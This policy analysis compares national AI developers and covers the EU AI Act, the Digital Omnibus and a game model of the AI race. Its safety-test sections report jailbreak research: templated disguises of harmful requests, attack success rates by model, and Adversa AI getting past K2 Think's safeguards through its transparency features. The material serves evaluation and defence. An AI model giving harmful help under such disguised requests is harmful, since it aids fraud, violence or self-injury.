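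The Act has probably also made Mistral more open about its data. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave the company zero for disclosing how it acquires training data, quoting its policy of not discussing its datasets. Mistral now publishes the training data summaries that the Act requires. AI Accountability Lab's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026) records that the company last updated its summary for Ministral on 31 July, two days before enforcement began. The summary is still vague, because it gives a figure of "more than 10 trillion" tokens, which could mean 11 trillion or 40 trillion.

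### The Digital Omnibus

The EU loosened the Act again with the Digital Omnibus, a law in force since 27 July 2026. It mainly delays the rules on high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or decide who gets a loan. These rules now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

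The Omnibus also tightens the Act by banning "nudification" apps, which create sexual images of real people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

The timetable for the duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk, did not change. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the start of enforcement for these models and the delay for high-risk systems. A bank that scores loan applicants with a Mistral model can therefore wait until December 2027 to meet the high-risk rules, while Mistral must meet its own duties now. France, Germany and Italy wanted nearly the opposite in 2023, when they argued that the risks lay in applications and that the law should concentrate on those.

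European and American companies pushed to delay the AI Act. In mid-2025 the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of 60 European companies, called for a pause. Signatories included founders of Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, as well as Mercedes-Benz, according to BeBeez. The American investment firm General Catalyst, which owns part of Mistral, had brought the coalition together. Dozens of start-ups had made a similar demand days earlier. The Commission still began applying the act's duties on AI models on time that August, and Mistral signed the code of practice within weeks of its founders' call for a pause.

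American companies had more money for lobbying. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million in 2025 to influence EU technology rules. That total covers many laws besides the AI Act. The Commission's main argument for a delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. Mistral's influence is therefore much harder to isolate in the Omnibus than in the 2023 negotiations.

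### What France pays and attracts

The French state supports Mistral as an investor and customer, but private and foreign investors play a larger visible role. In September 2025 the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led a €1.7 billion round that included Bpifrance, the French state investment bank (Caisse des Dépôts, *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI*, 2025). A year later Samsung led a €3 billion round that valued Mistral at more than €21 billion. Orrick (2026), the law firm that advised Mistral, calls this the largest equity round ever for a European technology company.

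Bpifrance invested again in 2026, alongside Luxembourg and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund (The French Tech Journal, 2026). The Commission must therefore police a developer in which an EU-backed fund has a stake, although a private firm, EQT, manages the fund. This is a milder version of the conflict of interest in South Korea.

Much of the new money goes into data centres. Mistral is spending €4 billion on sites in France and elsewhere in Europe, according to Euronews (2026). It borrowed $830 million in March 2026 to install 13,800 Nvidia chips near Paris, more than three times as many as it used for Large 4 (IntuitionLabs). It wants up to 1 gigawatt of capacity by 2030. Gulf money could add far more. In February 2025 France and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI campus in France with planned investment of €30 billion to €50 billion. That money would pay for infrastructure, and the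 customers need not be French developers.

Mistral's results have improved. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Large 4 scored 41 percent at its release in late October, one point above China's GLM-5.3. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent. Pierre Stock, a Mistral vice-president, also called Large 4 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity. But in Mistral's own chart of one independent cyber index, Large 4 scores 51 percent, behind two Chinese open-weight models at 56 and 57 percent.

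### Whether the Act held back European developers

The complaint against the Act has some merit. A small company has fewer lawyers to do the work and may hesitate to invest before it knows the details of a rule, and the code of practice appeared less than a month before the duties began. Mistral also depends more on Europe than American developers do, who can postpone a European launch and keep earning at home. Kaufmann (2026), in *Europe races to close AI gap with the US*, lists regulation and funding among the continent's remaining obstacles.

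The timing makes it hard to treat the Act as the main cause, because Europe was already behind when the model duties began in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that by January of that year, well-financed start-ups in Germany and Britain had faltered or stopped making major models, and Britain had by then left the EU. The prospect of regulation did not deter Mistral's backers, who put €105 million into its first round in June 2023, the month Parliament backed stricter duties. The company's valuation nearly doubled in the year before September 2026. It might have grown faster without the Act, but OpenAI and Anthropic face the same duties on models they sell in the EU.

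Capital and compute explain more of the gap. Sacra's *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI* estimates that Mistral had annualised revenue of $400 million in January 2026, compared with $14 billion for Anthropic a month later. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Stock told Nolan that Mistral trained Large 4 on a 10-megawatt cluster, "a fraction of what all the competitors use". Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's technology chief, said Europe has "no equivalent" to the American chips the company relies on (Gerut (2026), in *‘Getting control where we can’*).

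The home market is also weak, since only about 13.5 percent of EU enterprises use AI. In its policy programme, *European AI*, Mistral asks for a fast-track visa for AI researchers and engineers, but weaker safety duties would not make them easier to recruit. Stronger evidence against the Act would be a European developer that had as much money and computing power as Anthropic and still fell behind, or one that cancelled a model because of the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

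## How national models perform in safety tests

Mistral faces a stricter AI law than developers in India, Japan, South Korea, the Gulf or Singapore do. Yet its Large 3 model did worst of ten leading models in a 2026 test of resistance to harmful requests. The larger model from Sarvam in India, which has no AI law, did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the Indian part of the same test. Both results come from outside researchers, whose tests tend to produce much lower scores than national developers' own.

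### A first comparison, from October 2025

Chae and colleagues, at Seoul National University, tested nine models for resistance to attacks. They wrote ten harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb or cheat elderly people out of their money, and disguised each with 75 ready-made templates, making 750 attempts per model. They also sent the ten requests undisguised.

| Model | Country | Undisguised requests that worked (of 10) | Attack success rate |
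|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | United States | 1 | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | United States | 0 | 15.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | China | 0 | 32.3% |
| Typhoon 8B | Thailand | 1 | 34.0% |
| EXAONE 3 7.8B | South Korea | 1 | 36.5% |
| Mistral 123B | France | 2 | 56.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | China | 0 | 61.5% |
| Nordic Llama 3 8B | Sweden | 5 | 70.8% |
| Ministral 8B | France | 2 | 73.6% |

The Thai and Swedish models allow the cleanest comparison because both are retrained versions of Llama 3 8B. Attacks worked about twice as often on the Thai model, Typhoon, as on the original Llama, and four and a half times as often on the Swedish model. The developers wanted to teach Llama new languages and did not intend to weaken its refusals. Any state that adapts a foreign model, as Singapore does, runs the same risk.

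The study has limits. All nine models date from 2024, and six have 8 billion parameters or fewer, whereas LG's K-EXAONE has 236 billion. The researchers used one attack method and only ten underlying requests, so the gap between Typhoon and EXAONE means little. The published requests are in English. None of the models came from India, Japan, Singapore or the Gulf.

The study also tested cultural knowledge in six languages, and the results undercut a common argument for national models. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 88 percent of the Korean questions correctly, while HyperCLOVA X, from the Korean company Naver, answered 72 percent correctly. But HyperCLOVA X beat large French and Chinese models by about 15 points, so its Korean training probably helped.

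### A larger test in ten countries

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tests newer and larger models with 450 disguised harmful requests for each of ten countries, written in the country's main language. Native speakers chose the underlying requests, many of which involve local crimes, such as fraud with the large deposits that Korean tenants pay. An OpenAI model judged whether each answer gave harmful help, refused, or was irrelevant or incoherent. It agreed with human judges 83 percent of the time.

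Researchers tested ten leading models on all ten countries. Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 2.8 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6, at 5.9 percent. The success rate was 18.1 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3.5, 47.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 92.0 percent for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 98.8 percent for Mistral Large 3.

Each of 27 local models was tested only on requests from its own country. The last column of the table below gives the average attack success rate of the ten leading models on the same requests.

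| Model | Country | Harmful help | Irrelevant or incoherent | Refusal | Leading models' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | India | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% | 42.2% |
| BharatGen Param2 17B | India | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% | 42.2% |
| LG K-EXAONE 236B | South Korea | 45.6% | 3.6% | 50.8% | 52.8% |
| Upstage Solar 100B | South Korea | 32.0% | 33.1% | 34.9% | 52.8% |
| Falcon H1 34B | UAE | 35% or more | 1.8% | 63.2% or less | 57.0% |
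| K2 Think V2 70B | UAE | 35% or more | 42.4% | 22.6% or less | 57.0% |

The figures for the two Emirati models, Falcon and K2 Think V2, are bounds. Only seven local models had attack success rates below 35 percent, and neither of these was among them, so attacks succeeded against both at least 35 percent of the time. Their refusal rates can therefore be no higher than 65 percent minus the share of irrelevant answers.

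BharatGen's model has the lowest attack success rate in the table, but mostly because it failed to give relevant answers. It refused only 3 percent of the requests. Such a model will become more dangerous as it becomes more capable, unless its developer also teaches it to refuse. Sarvam's model refused nearly two-thirds of the requests and almost always understood them, so its result reflects real safeguards. The two developers work under the same law and receive support from the same ministry.

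Some details of the test may have affected the ranking. The researchers reached Sarvam through the company's online service, which may have filters that a downloaded copy lacks. They ran K2 Think V2 at a setting its developer does not recommend, which could have made its answers less coherent. They also developed the attacks against older OpenAI and Google models, which may have put those companies' newer models at a disadvantage. They counted an attack as successful even if it drew only partial or indirect guidance, which raises every model's rate.

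The authors included staff from Microsoft, the Korean telecoms company KT and South Korea's AI Safety Institute. None tested a model from their own employer, but the ministry that oversees the institute also supported the Korean models. The test did not cover models from Saudi Arabia or Singapore, such as ALLaM and SEA-LION.

A separate part of the test hid a local taboo or legal risk inside an ordinary request, such as a question about planning an event. K-EXAONE detected the problem in 30 percent of the Korean cases, while the ten leading models averaged 60 percent. No other local model did as well on its own country's cases. Sarvam's larger model detected 7 percent of the Indian problems, and Falcon detected 1 percent of the Emirati ones. Local training has therefore not yet made these models better than foreign ones at detecting local sensitivities.

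### Developers' own scores

LG reports much better safety results for K-EXAONE than the outside test, *XL-SafetyBench*, does. On KGC-Safety, a test LG designed, the model gave safe answers in 96.1 percent of cases, up from 58.0 percent for its predecessor, EXAONE 4.0. According to the *K-EXAONE Technical Report*, the test has 2,260 cases, ten for each of 226 kinds of risk. Only a fifth are adversarial, and 40 percent are undisguised requests. The attack success rates in *XL-SafetyBench* come entirely from disguised harmful requests, which explains some of the difference.

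LG also decided what counts as safe. Its categories include incitement to violence and privacy violations, as well as territorial disputes and propaganda that breaks South Korea's National Security Act. So a model can lose points for departing from Korean law or LG's account of the historical consensus, even if its answer wouldn't help anyone commit violence or fraud.

LG also used WildJailbreak, a public test it did not write, and K-EXAONE scored 89.9 there, up from its predecessor's 62.8. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b did better, scoring 98.2. K-EXAONE beat it only on LG's own test, KGC-Safety, where gpt-oss-120b scored 92.5.

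MBZUAI's figures for K2 Think V2 differ even more from the outside results. The university reported safety rates of 97 to 98 percent in three of four areas, but the model refused fewer than a quarter of the disguised Arabic requests in *XL-SafetyBench*. The tests used different requests, so MBZUAI's figures could still be right, but the gap shows that a developer's score may be a poor guide to how a model behaves under attack in the local language.

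Kakao, another Korean developer, published safety test results for two small Kanana-2 models in the summer of 2026. Open Source For You's *Kanana-2 Outscores Gemma And Qwen On AI Safety* gives both a score of 0.70, slightly above Google's Gemma (0.66 to 0.68) and further above Qwen models of similar size (0.58 to 0.62). Kakao helped build the test, AssurAI, with the Korean university KAIST and the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), according to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation*.

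In June 2026 KT released KSAFE-MM, a test set that others can use. KT developed it with Korea University, and it contains 14,135 cases that combine text and images. Asia Business Daily's *KT Unveils Korea-Specific AI Benchmark Covering Rental Fraud and Dokdo Dispute* reports that KT ran it on 12 models, including Gemma and HyperCLOVA X. KT automated most of the case writing and also tried the method in Japanese. A country with few safety researchers could adapt the method with much less work than writing thousands of cases by hand.

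### South Korea's official tests

The Korean government published its first safety evaluation of a domestic model on 29 December 2025. Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5 scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 on several measures, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both foreign models dated from mid-2024, so the result does not show how Kanana compares with the safest models of its time.

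Edaily reports that the science ministry, the AI Safety Institute and TTA carried out the evaluation. This makes the test more independent than one Kakao ran itself, but the ministry promotes Korean AI, and TTA worked with Kakao on AssurAI.

Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* reports that by August 2026 the institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, none of them before release. South Korea had no legal or institutional channel for receiving models in advance. The ministry defended its record by pointing out that the institute had published its evaluation of Kanana, which governments rarely do for commercial models. The developer of an online service can still use the institute's findings to correct a fault after launch, but the findings come too late for an open-weight model.

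### The failure of K2 Think's safeguards

MBZUAI and G42 released the first version of K2 Think in September 2025. Soon afterwards, the security company Adversa AI got past its safeguards and obtained instructions for stealing a car. SecurityWeek's *UAE's K2 Think AI Jailbroken Through Its Own Transparency Features* reports that Adversa exploited a feature meant to make the system easier to understand. Adversa did not expect the same attack to work on most mainstream chatbots, because they reveal less to users.

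One successful demonstration does not establish a failure rate, and instructions for stealing a car add little to what a search engine provides. Still, the developers seem not to have tested the finished product thoroughly, since a small outside team found the weakness quickly. A developer can give independent auditors information that it does not show to every user, which weakens Adversa's broader conclusion that explainability and security may be fundamentally incompatible.

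### The Seoul commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define what level of severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. They also agreed to publish, by the Paris summit in February 2025, a safety framework explaining how they would do this.

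Mistral, G42, Naver, Samsung, Canada's Cohere and TII, the maker of Falcon, all signed. The 16 signatories included no developer from India, Japan, Singapore or Saudi Arabia, and none of the three finalists in South Korea's national contest (LG, SK Telecom and Upstage).

Naver published its framework in June 2024 and G42 in February 2025. Mistral and TII missed the deadline. Mistral has since signed the EU's code of practice, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to have a framework.

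It is much harder to find evidence that a national developer has let such a framework decide a release. Mistral came closest when it held back the weights of Large 4 for about three weeks while outsiders attacked the model, though it always intended to release them. G42's framework concentrates on biological weapons and cyberattacks. A model too weak to help much with either can comply with the framework and still be poor at refusing harmful requests, so the K2 Think failure did not necessarily breach G42's promise.

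### Frontier models also fail

Persistent attackers can also get harmful answers from the strongest commercial models. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated attacks on three Anthropic models, based on 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models classified the answer as harmful. The most effective type of attack succeeded on 8.5 percent of requests for Opus 4.8, 5.0 percent for Fable 5 and 8.8 percent for Fable 5.1.

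The newest of the three models was therefore not the safest, although the institute used a different model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, which may have affected the result. These percentages are not directly comparable with those in *XL-SafetyBench*, which used different attacks and a looser definition of a successful attack. In both tests, Anthropic's models refused most disguised requests, but no model refused them all.

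### When weak refusals matter

A simple formula helps to show how much a weak safeguard matters. The extra harm from misuse is roughly

*H* = *n* × *a* × *u*,

where *n* is the number of malicious attempts, *a* is the attack success rate and *u* is the extra harm that each successful answer makes possible, compared with what the attacker could get elsewhere.

For a weak model, *u* is close to zero for most serious crimes. Its instructions for a cyberattack may be wrong, or a stronger free model may give better ones. Suppose each answer from a frontier model added 100 times as much harm as one from a weak model. With equal numbers of attempts, attackers who succeeded 5 percent of the time against the frontier model would do more than five times as much harm as attackers who succeeded 90 percent of the time against the weak one. As national models improve, *u* rises, so a refusal rate that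 was once tolerable can become dangerous.

Even weak models can cause some kinds of harm. They can give a person in crisis harmful advice on self-injury, which requires no technical skill to write. They can also help with local crimes such as rental fraud, which depend on fluent language and local knowledge.

Users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, so for a determined attacker *a* approaches 100 percent, regardless of the developer's test results. Refusals still deter casual misuse and protect people who use the model through an ordinary app.

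None of the scores above measure what a model could do once someone has removed its safeguards, and government tests before release may not measure this either. Money Today reports that American officials and companies discussed exempting open-weight models from planned tests of cyberattack abilities.

Open-weight models also tend to refuse less even before anyone removes their refusals. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that they did worst when an independent project compared leading models working as agents. But Qwen3.5, which is also open-weight, resisted attacks better than GPT-5.4 in *XL-SafetyBench*. A developer can still train an open-weight model to refuse well, although others can later remove those refusals.

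### Light rules, small budgets or low priority

The test results do not show that light regulation causes weak safeguards. In *XL-SafetyBench*, attack success rates for American companies ranged from 2.8 percent for Anthropic to 92.0 percent for Meta, although both are subject to the same national law. Sarvam and BharatGen also had very different refusal rates under the same Indian policy.

Small budgets and inexperience explain more, but not everything. Larger local models tended to give fewer irrelevant answers, though the relationship was weak (*r* = −0.38). A small team may struggle to build a model that understands a disguised request at all. But Meta is one of the world's richest companies, and on requests from India its model gave harmful help far more often than Sarvam's.

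How much a developer cares about refusals seems to matter at least as much. LG's scores rose sharply in one generation, after it drew up a detailed list of risks and trained the model on safety. LG also had more chips, so its attention to refusals was not the only change. It released K-EXAONE about two weeks before South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect, and the Act's frontier duties would not have covered the model anyway.

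These results don't show that binding duties would be useless. Anthropic's results show that a developer can build strong refusals without being forced to, but Meta's show that others may not, and a legal duty would matter most for those developers. But no national developer in these tests was under an enforceable duty to make its model resist attacks. Mistral did not classify Large 3 as a systemic-risk model, and the EU could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, after the test.

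Mistral could soon provide better evidence. If Large 4 or a successor falls under the EU's stricter duties, researchers could repeat the attacks on it and compare the results with Large 3's. A large improvement would not by itself prove that the law worked, because Mistral has also gained money and experience. The improvement would be stronger evidence if similar developers outside the EU, with similar resources, had not improved as much.

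## Does the policy intensify the AI race?

A national developer could intensify the race directly, by coming so close to the leading laboratories that they cut safety work to stay ahead. It could also do so indirectly, by sending those laboratories money, chips or ideas, or by giving politicians an argument against rules. A simple game theory model shows why the direct effect depends on how far behind the national developer is.

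### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

*c* − *s*,

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

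A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, ranging from 0 (it does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). A high μ means that skill counts for more than risk-taking, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

The safety level that teams settle on depends on what they know, and it can never exceed 1:

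- If nobody knows any team's capability, *s* = μ / (*en*).
- If each team knows only its own capability *x*, *s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1).
- If everyone knows every capability, the leader chooses *s* = Δ / *e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

The last case is the closest to today's race, because outside testers publish scores for new models, although laboratories also have unreleased models that rivals cannot see. The formula comes from comparing the second team's expected payoffs from overtaking the leader and from letting it win. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then also just below *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The two payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ / *e*. If the leader took more precautions than this, the second team could expect to gain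 by cutting its safety enough to overtake.

Suppose leader A has a capability of 1.8, leader B has 1.5, and enmity is 0.5. A leads by 0.3, so it chooses a safety level of 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Now a third team enters.

| Entrant's capability | Distance behind A | A's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entrant | – | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |

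The weakest entrant cannot win even if it takes no precautions, because A's score is 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2. The entrant at 1.3 could win only with a safety level below 0.1, so it does better by letting A win, which is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to it. Only the entrant at 1.7 changes A's choice, because it replaces B as the nearest rival.

Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity and leave out governments, but both assumptions are easy to relax. If the entrant at 1.7 had an enmity of only 0.15, it would leave A's safety at 0.6. If instead its government enforced a minimum safety level of 0.3, the entrant's best possible score would be 1.4, so A could raise its safety to 0.4 and still win. The risk of disaster would fall from 80 to 60 percent. The same rule would change nothing for an entrant at 0.4 or 1.3. Light rules for a national developer therefore make this race more dangerous only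 if the developer is close to the front.

Adding teams can also raise or lower the risk, depending on what they know about each other's capabilities. With capabilities between 0 and 2 and an enmity of 0.5, the average risk when all capabilities are public is 23 percent for two teams and 32 percent for three. This increase overstates the effect of adding a typical national developer, because it assumes the third team is as likely to lead as the others. When teams know only their own capabilities and μ = 4, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five, because the winner of a larger field is more likely to be a strong team that sees no need to take risks.

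Armstrong and colleagues assume that safety precautions only hold a team back. In practice, a bank or hospital may refuse to buy an unreliable model, which rewards some precautions. The race also has no single finishing line, and a team that falls behind can copy part of the leader's work. These differences make the percentages useless as forecasts, but the gap between the leaders and their nearest rival is still worth watching.

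### How far behind national models are

In July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* presented developers in France, South Korea and the Emirates as possible successors to Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, allows a rough check of that claim. The Korean contest also used this index.

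| Model | Country | Score | Index version or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | United States | 63 | 4.1.1 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 57 | July 2026 |
| Motif 3 | South Korea | 47 | 4.1.1 |
| Solar Pro 4 | South Korea | 42 | August 2026 |
| A.X K2 | South Korea | 35 | 4.1.1 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | South Korea | 31 | 4.1.1 |
| K2 Horizon | UAE | 31 | Not stated |
| K2-V2 | UAE | 14 | 4.1.1 |
| Sarvam 105B | India | 18 | April 2026 |
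| Mistral Large 4 | France | 26 | 5.0.1 |

A model's score depends heavily on the version of the index. Raschka (2026), who tracks the index, warns that a change in score may reflect new tests as well as better models. Opper's *Motif 3* lists Motif's model at 33.6 on another version, compared with 47 on version 4.1.1. The table therefore does not show that Mistral's model is weaker than Motif's.

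South Korea's position is the best documented. Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis placed the country a solid third in AI, and gave part of the credit to public investment and the national model contest. But the Korean model Motif 3 was 16 points below Claude Opus 5, whose score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs K2-V2*. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) says that a gap of ten points or more has almost always meant a clear step up in ability. Cheap Chinese models are also ahead of Motif. The programmer Simon Willison reported a score of 50 for a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash that costs about three cents per task.

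In the Emirates, MBZUAI released the six K2 Horizon models on 3 September 2026. The largest has 375 billion parameters and scores 31, compared with a median of 18 for comparable open-weight models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*. In India, Sarvam's two models scored lower in the spring, at 18 and 12, up from 8 for the company's earlier model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026).

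Mistral scores 26 in Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, but its performance is uneven across areas. Raschka calculates 40.6 for knowledge work but only 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science, two abilities that matter if developers use AI to speed up AI research.

The evidence for Japan is older and comes from a different test, the National Institute of Informatics' 2024 comparison with GPT-3.5. All these comparisons also understate what some national models do best, because the index relies mainly on English and does not fully measure ability in other languages.

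The leading developers have much closer rivals than those in middle powers. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol was within one point of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Kimi K3 was within three, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. If Anthropic or OpenAI cuts its safety testing to stay ahead, the nearest threat to its lead is the other company, followed by the best Chinese developers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is publicly known to have released a model early because of Mistral, Motif or Sarvam.

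Motif's costs are the main reason to expect closer entrants. The company has fewer than 30 employees, had raised $17 million and used 768 Nvidia B200 chips. Kan and colleagues estimate the computing cost of Motif 3, experiments included, at about $15 million. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* gives about 12.5 trillion training tokens. With 13 billion parameters in use for each token, the main run took roughly

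6 × (1.3 × 10^10) × (1.25 × 10^13) ≈ 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

This is less than two-thirds of what LG used for the first K-EXAONE and under a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. So a small team can come within ten points of Kimi K3 with too little compute to trigger the extra duties that European or Korean law places on frontier models. Closing the remaining gap may take far more compute, because the leading developers keep improving their models.

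### Chips, capital and data centres

The policy's strongest indirect link to the AI race is infrastructure. Kan and colleagues describe a South Korean plan, announced in July, to invest $919 billion in data centres with 8.4 gigawatts of capacity by 2029 and 18.4 gigawatts by 2035. Motif's chips draw less than 2 megawatts, so the 2029 capacity alone would be more than 4,000 times what they use. Even a much larger national model would need only a small part of it. Kan and colleagues expect much of the capacity to go to Anthropic or OpenAI.

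If they are right, a project that officials defend partly on the grounds of AI sovereignty will give the leading American laboratories more computing power. Korea could later reserve the data centres for its own developers, but it would then have to turn away the customers who are likely to pay for them.

Nvidia also gains from national programmes because they give it more buyers. Kan and colleagues argue that Anthropic and OpenAI are taking a growing share of new computing capacity, which could leave Nvidia dependent on two main customers, or about seven counting the large cloud companies. In Korea, SK Group has committed to 2 gigawatts of Nvidia's next-generation systems and Naver to 200 megawatts.

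Chip purchases by national developers probably slow the AI race slightly at first and speed it up later, though the size of either effect is unknown. While chips are scarce, each one that a Korean or Indian developer buys is unavailable to OpenAI, and competition among buyers raises prices. Over several years, the same sales help Nvidia pay for better chips and encourage suppliers to build more factories.

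Gulf capital affects the race more directly. Chatham House judges that the Emirates' investments help the United States reinforce its global dominance. Buying a share of an American laboratory, or building a data centre for one, adds to the leader's capability whether or not Falcon improves. Europe is a partial counterexample, since ASML, Samsung and Bpifrance invested in Mistral, which competes with the leaders.

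### Talent and open models

There is less evidence that national programmes affect the race by moving talent between countries. Kan and colleagues report that the Korean government offered each team in its contest about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted. If a team did hire a researcher from an American laboratory, that laboratory would slow slightly. Kan and colleagues also suggest that Motif, which lost its state support when the ministry eliminated it from the contest, may have to leave Korea to find money and chips. Korea would then have helped to train a team that strengthens another country's industry.

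Open-weight releases could spread useful methods. MBZUAI published K2 Horizon's training data, code and methods along with its weights, so any laboratory can study how it works. MBZUAI (2026) calls this the largest fully open release in history. So far, however, middle powers have done most of the borrowing. Naver lost its place in the Korean contest because its entry used image and sound components from Alibaba's Qwen. SEA-LION and ALLaM also build on foreign models. Sarvam adapted its earlier model from Mistral Small, which came from another national developer.

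None of these cases shows a frontier laboratory building on a national model. That would become more likely if a national developer found a cheaper training method, because a frontier laboratory with far more chips could apply it on a larger scale. A strong free model could also push down American companies' prices, which might leave them less to spend on research or make them hurry to release something better.

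### Foreign competition as an argument against rules

The clearest recorded case of politicians using a national developer in this way is in Brussels. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, two small developers without a frontier model, lobbied for the French and German campaign of 2023, which helped to soften a safety rule that also covers frontier developers such as OpenAI and Google.

Officials in Washington and Beijing mainly cite competition with each other. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay in favour of national models, notes that the US AI Action Plan values open-source models for geostrategic reasons and that China's premier has made a vibrant open-source ecosystem an official aim. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has similarly defended open-weight models as a foundation of American AI leadership.

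Middle powers appear in the AI race mostly as a market. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes them as partners, consumers and suppliers, and argues that the United States has a narrow and probably shrinking window to shape how AI spreads. National programmes could make American officials more eager to export models before customers find an alternative, which could weigh against a cautious release. The restrictions of June 2026 suggest that security concerns can still override the push to export, at least for a few weeks.

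### Carnegie's four scenarios

The effect of national developers may change as the technology develops. In October 2026 Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace set out four possible futures for middle powers, combining fast or slow frontier progress with a large or small gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives.

In the "Chokepoint World" scenario, progress is fast and the gap is large. One or a few companies build systems that others cannot easily copy. Huge amounts of computing power drive the gains, and laboratories learn to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips and pulls rapidly away from China. It then has both the means and the motive to restrict foreign access.

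The other three scenarios are "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage". Their names fit the remaining combinations as follows.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Slower progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Faster progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, a national developer resembles the entrant with a capability of 0.4. It is too far behind for its safety choices to influence the leaders. Middle powers still affect the race by supplying or withholding hardware, such as Dutch chip-printing machines or Korean memory chips. Tiered Access would put national developers in much the same position, though slower progress would give them more time to catch up.

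National developers could influence the leaders directly if the gap between them is small. With many teams close to the front, the lead Δ is shorter, which on its own lowers the leader's safety. But a small gap also makes winning less valuable, because customers can soon get something nearly as good elsewhere, and this may reduce enmity *e*. Since both Δ and *e* may fall, the ratio Δ / *e*, and with it the leader's safety, could go up or down. The danger is greatest when progress is fast and governments believe that even a brief lead could be decisive in war or cyberattacks, because enmity then stays high while the lead is short. With slower progress, the same small gap would look more like ordinary commercial competition.

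The present has features of more than one scenario. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026, which suggests a small gap. The June cut-off fits a large gap better. Winter-Levy and co-authors think the world may move between scenarios, and warn that the speed of progress and the size of the lead are linked, since large training runs can increase both.

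### Whether middle powers should try to reach the frontier

So far, national developers have mostly been too weak to influence the leaders directly. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment wants to change that by having allied democracies build their own frontier models together, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. In an interview presented by Tom Reed, he argues that countries that own frontier AI will keep pulling further ahead, while the others remain customers with little bargaining power.

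Leicht's budget comes to $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what Brookings expects five American companies to invest in 2026. South Korea's separate frontier programme, at about 16 trillion won, is roughly 2 percent of Leicht's total. His argument therefore gives little support to a country trying to build frontier models alone.

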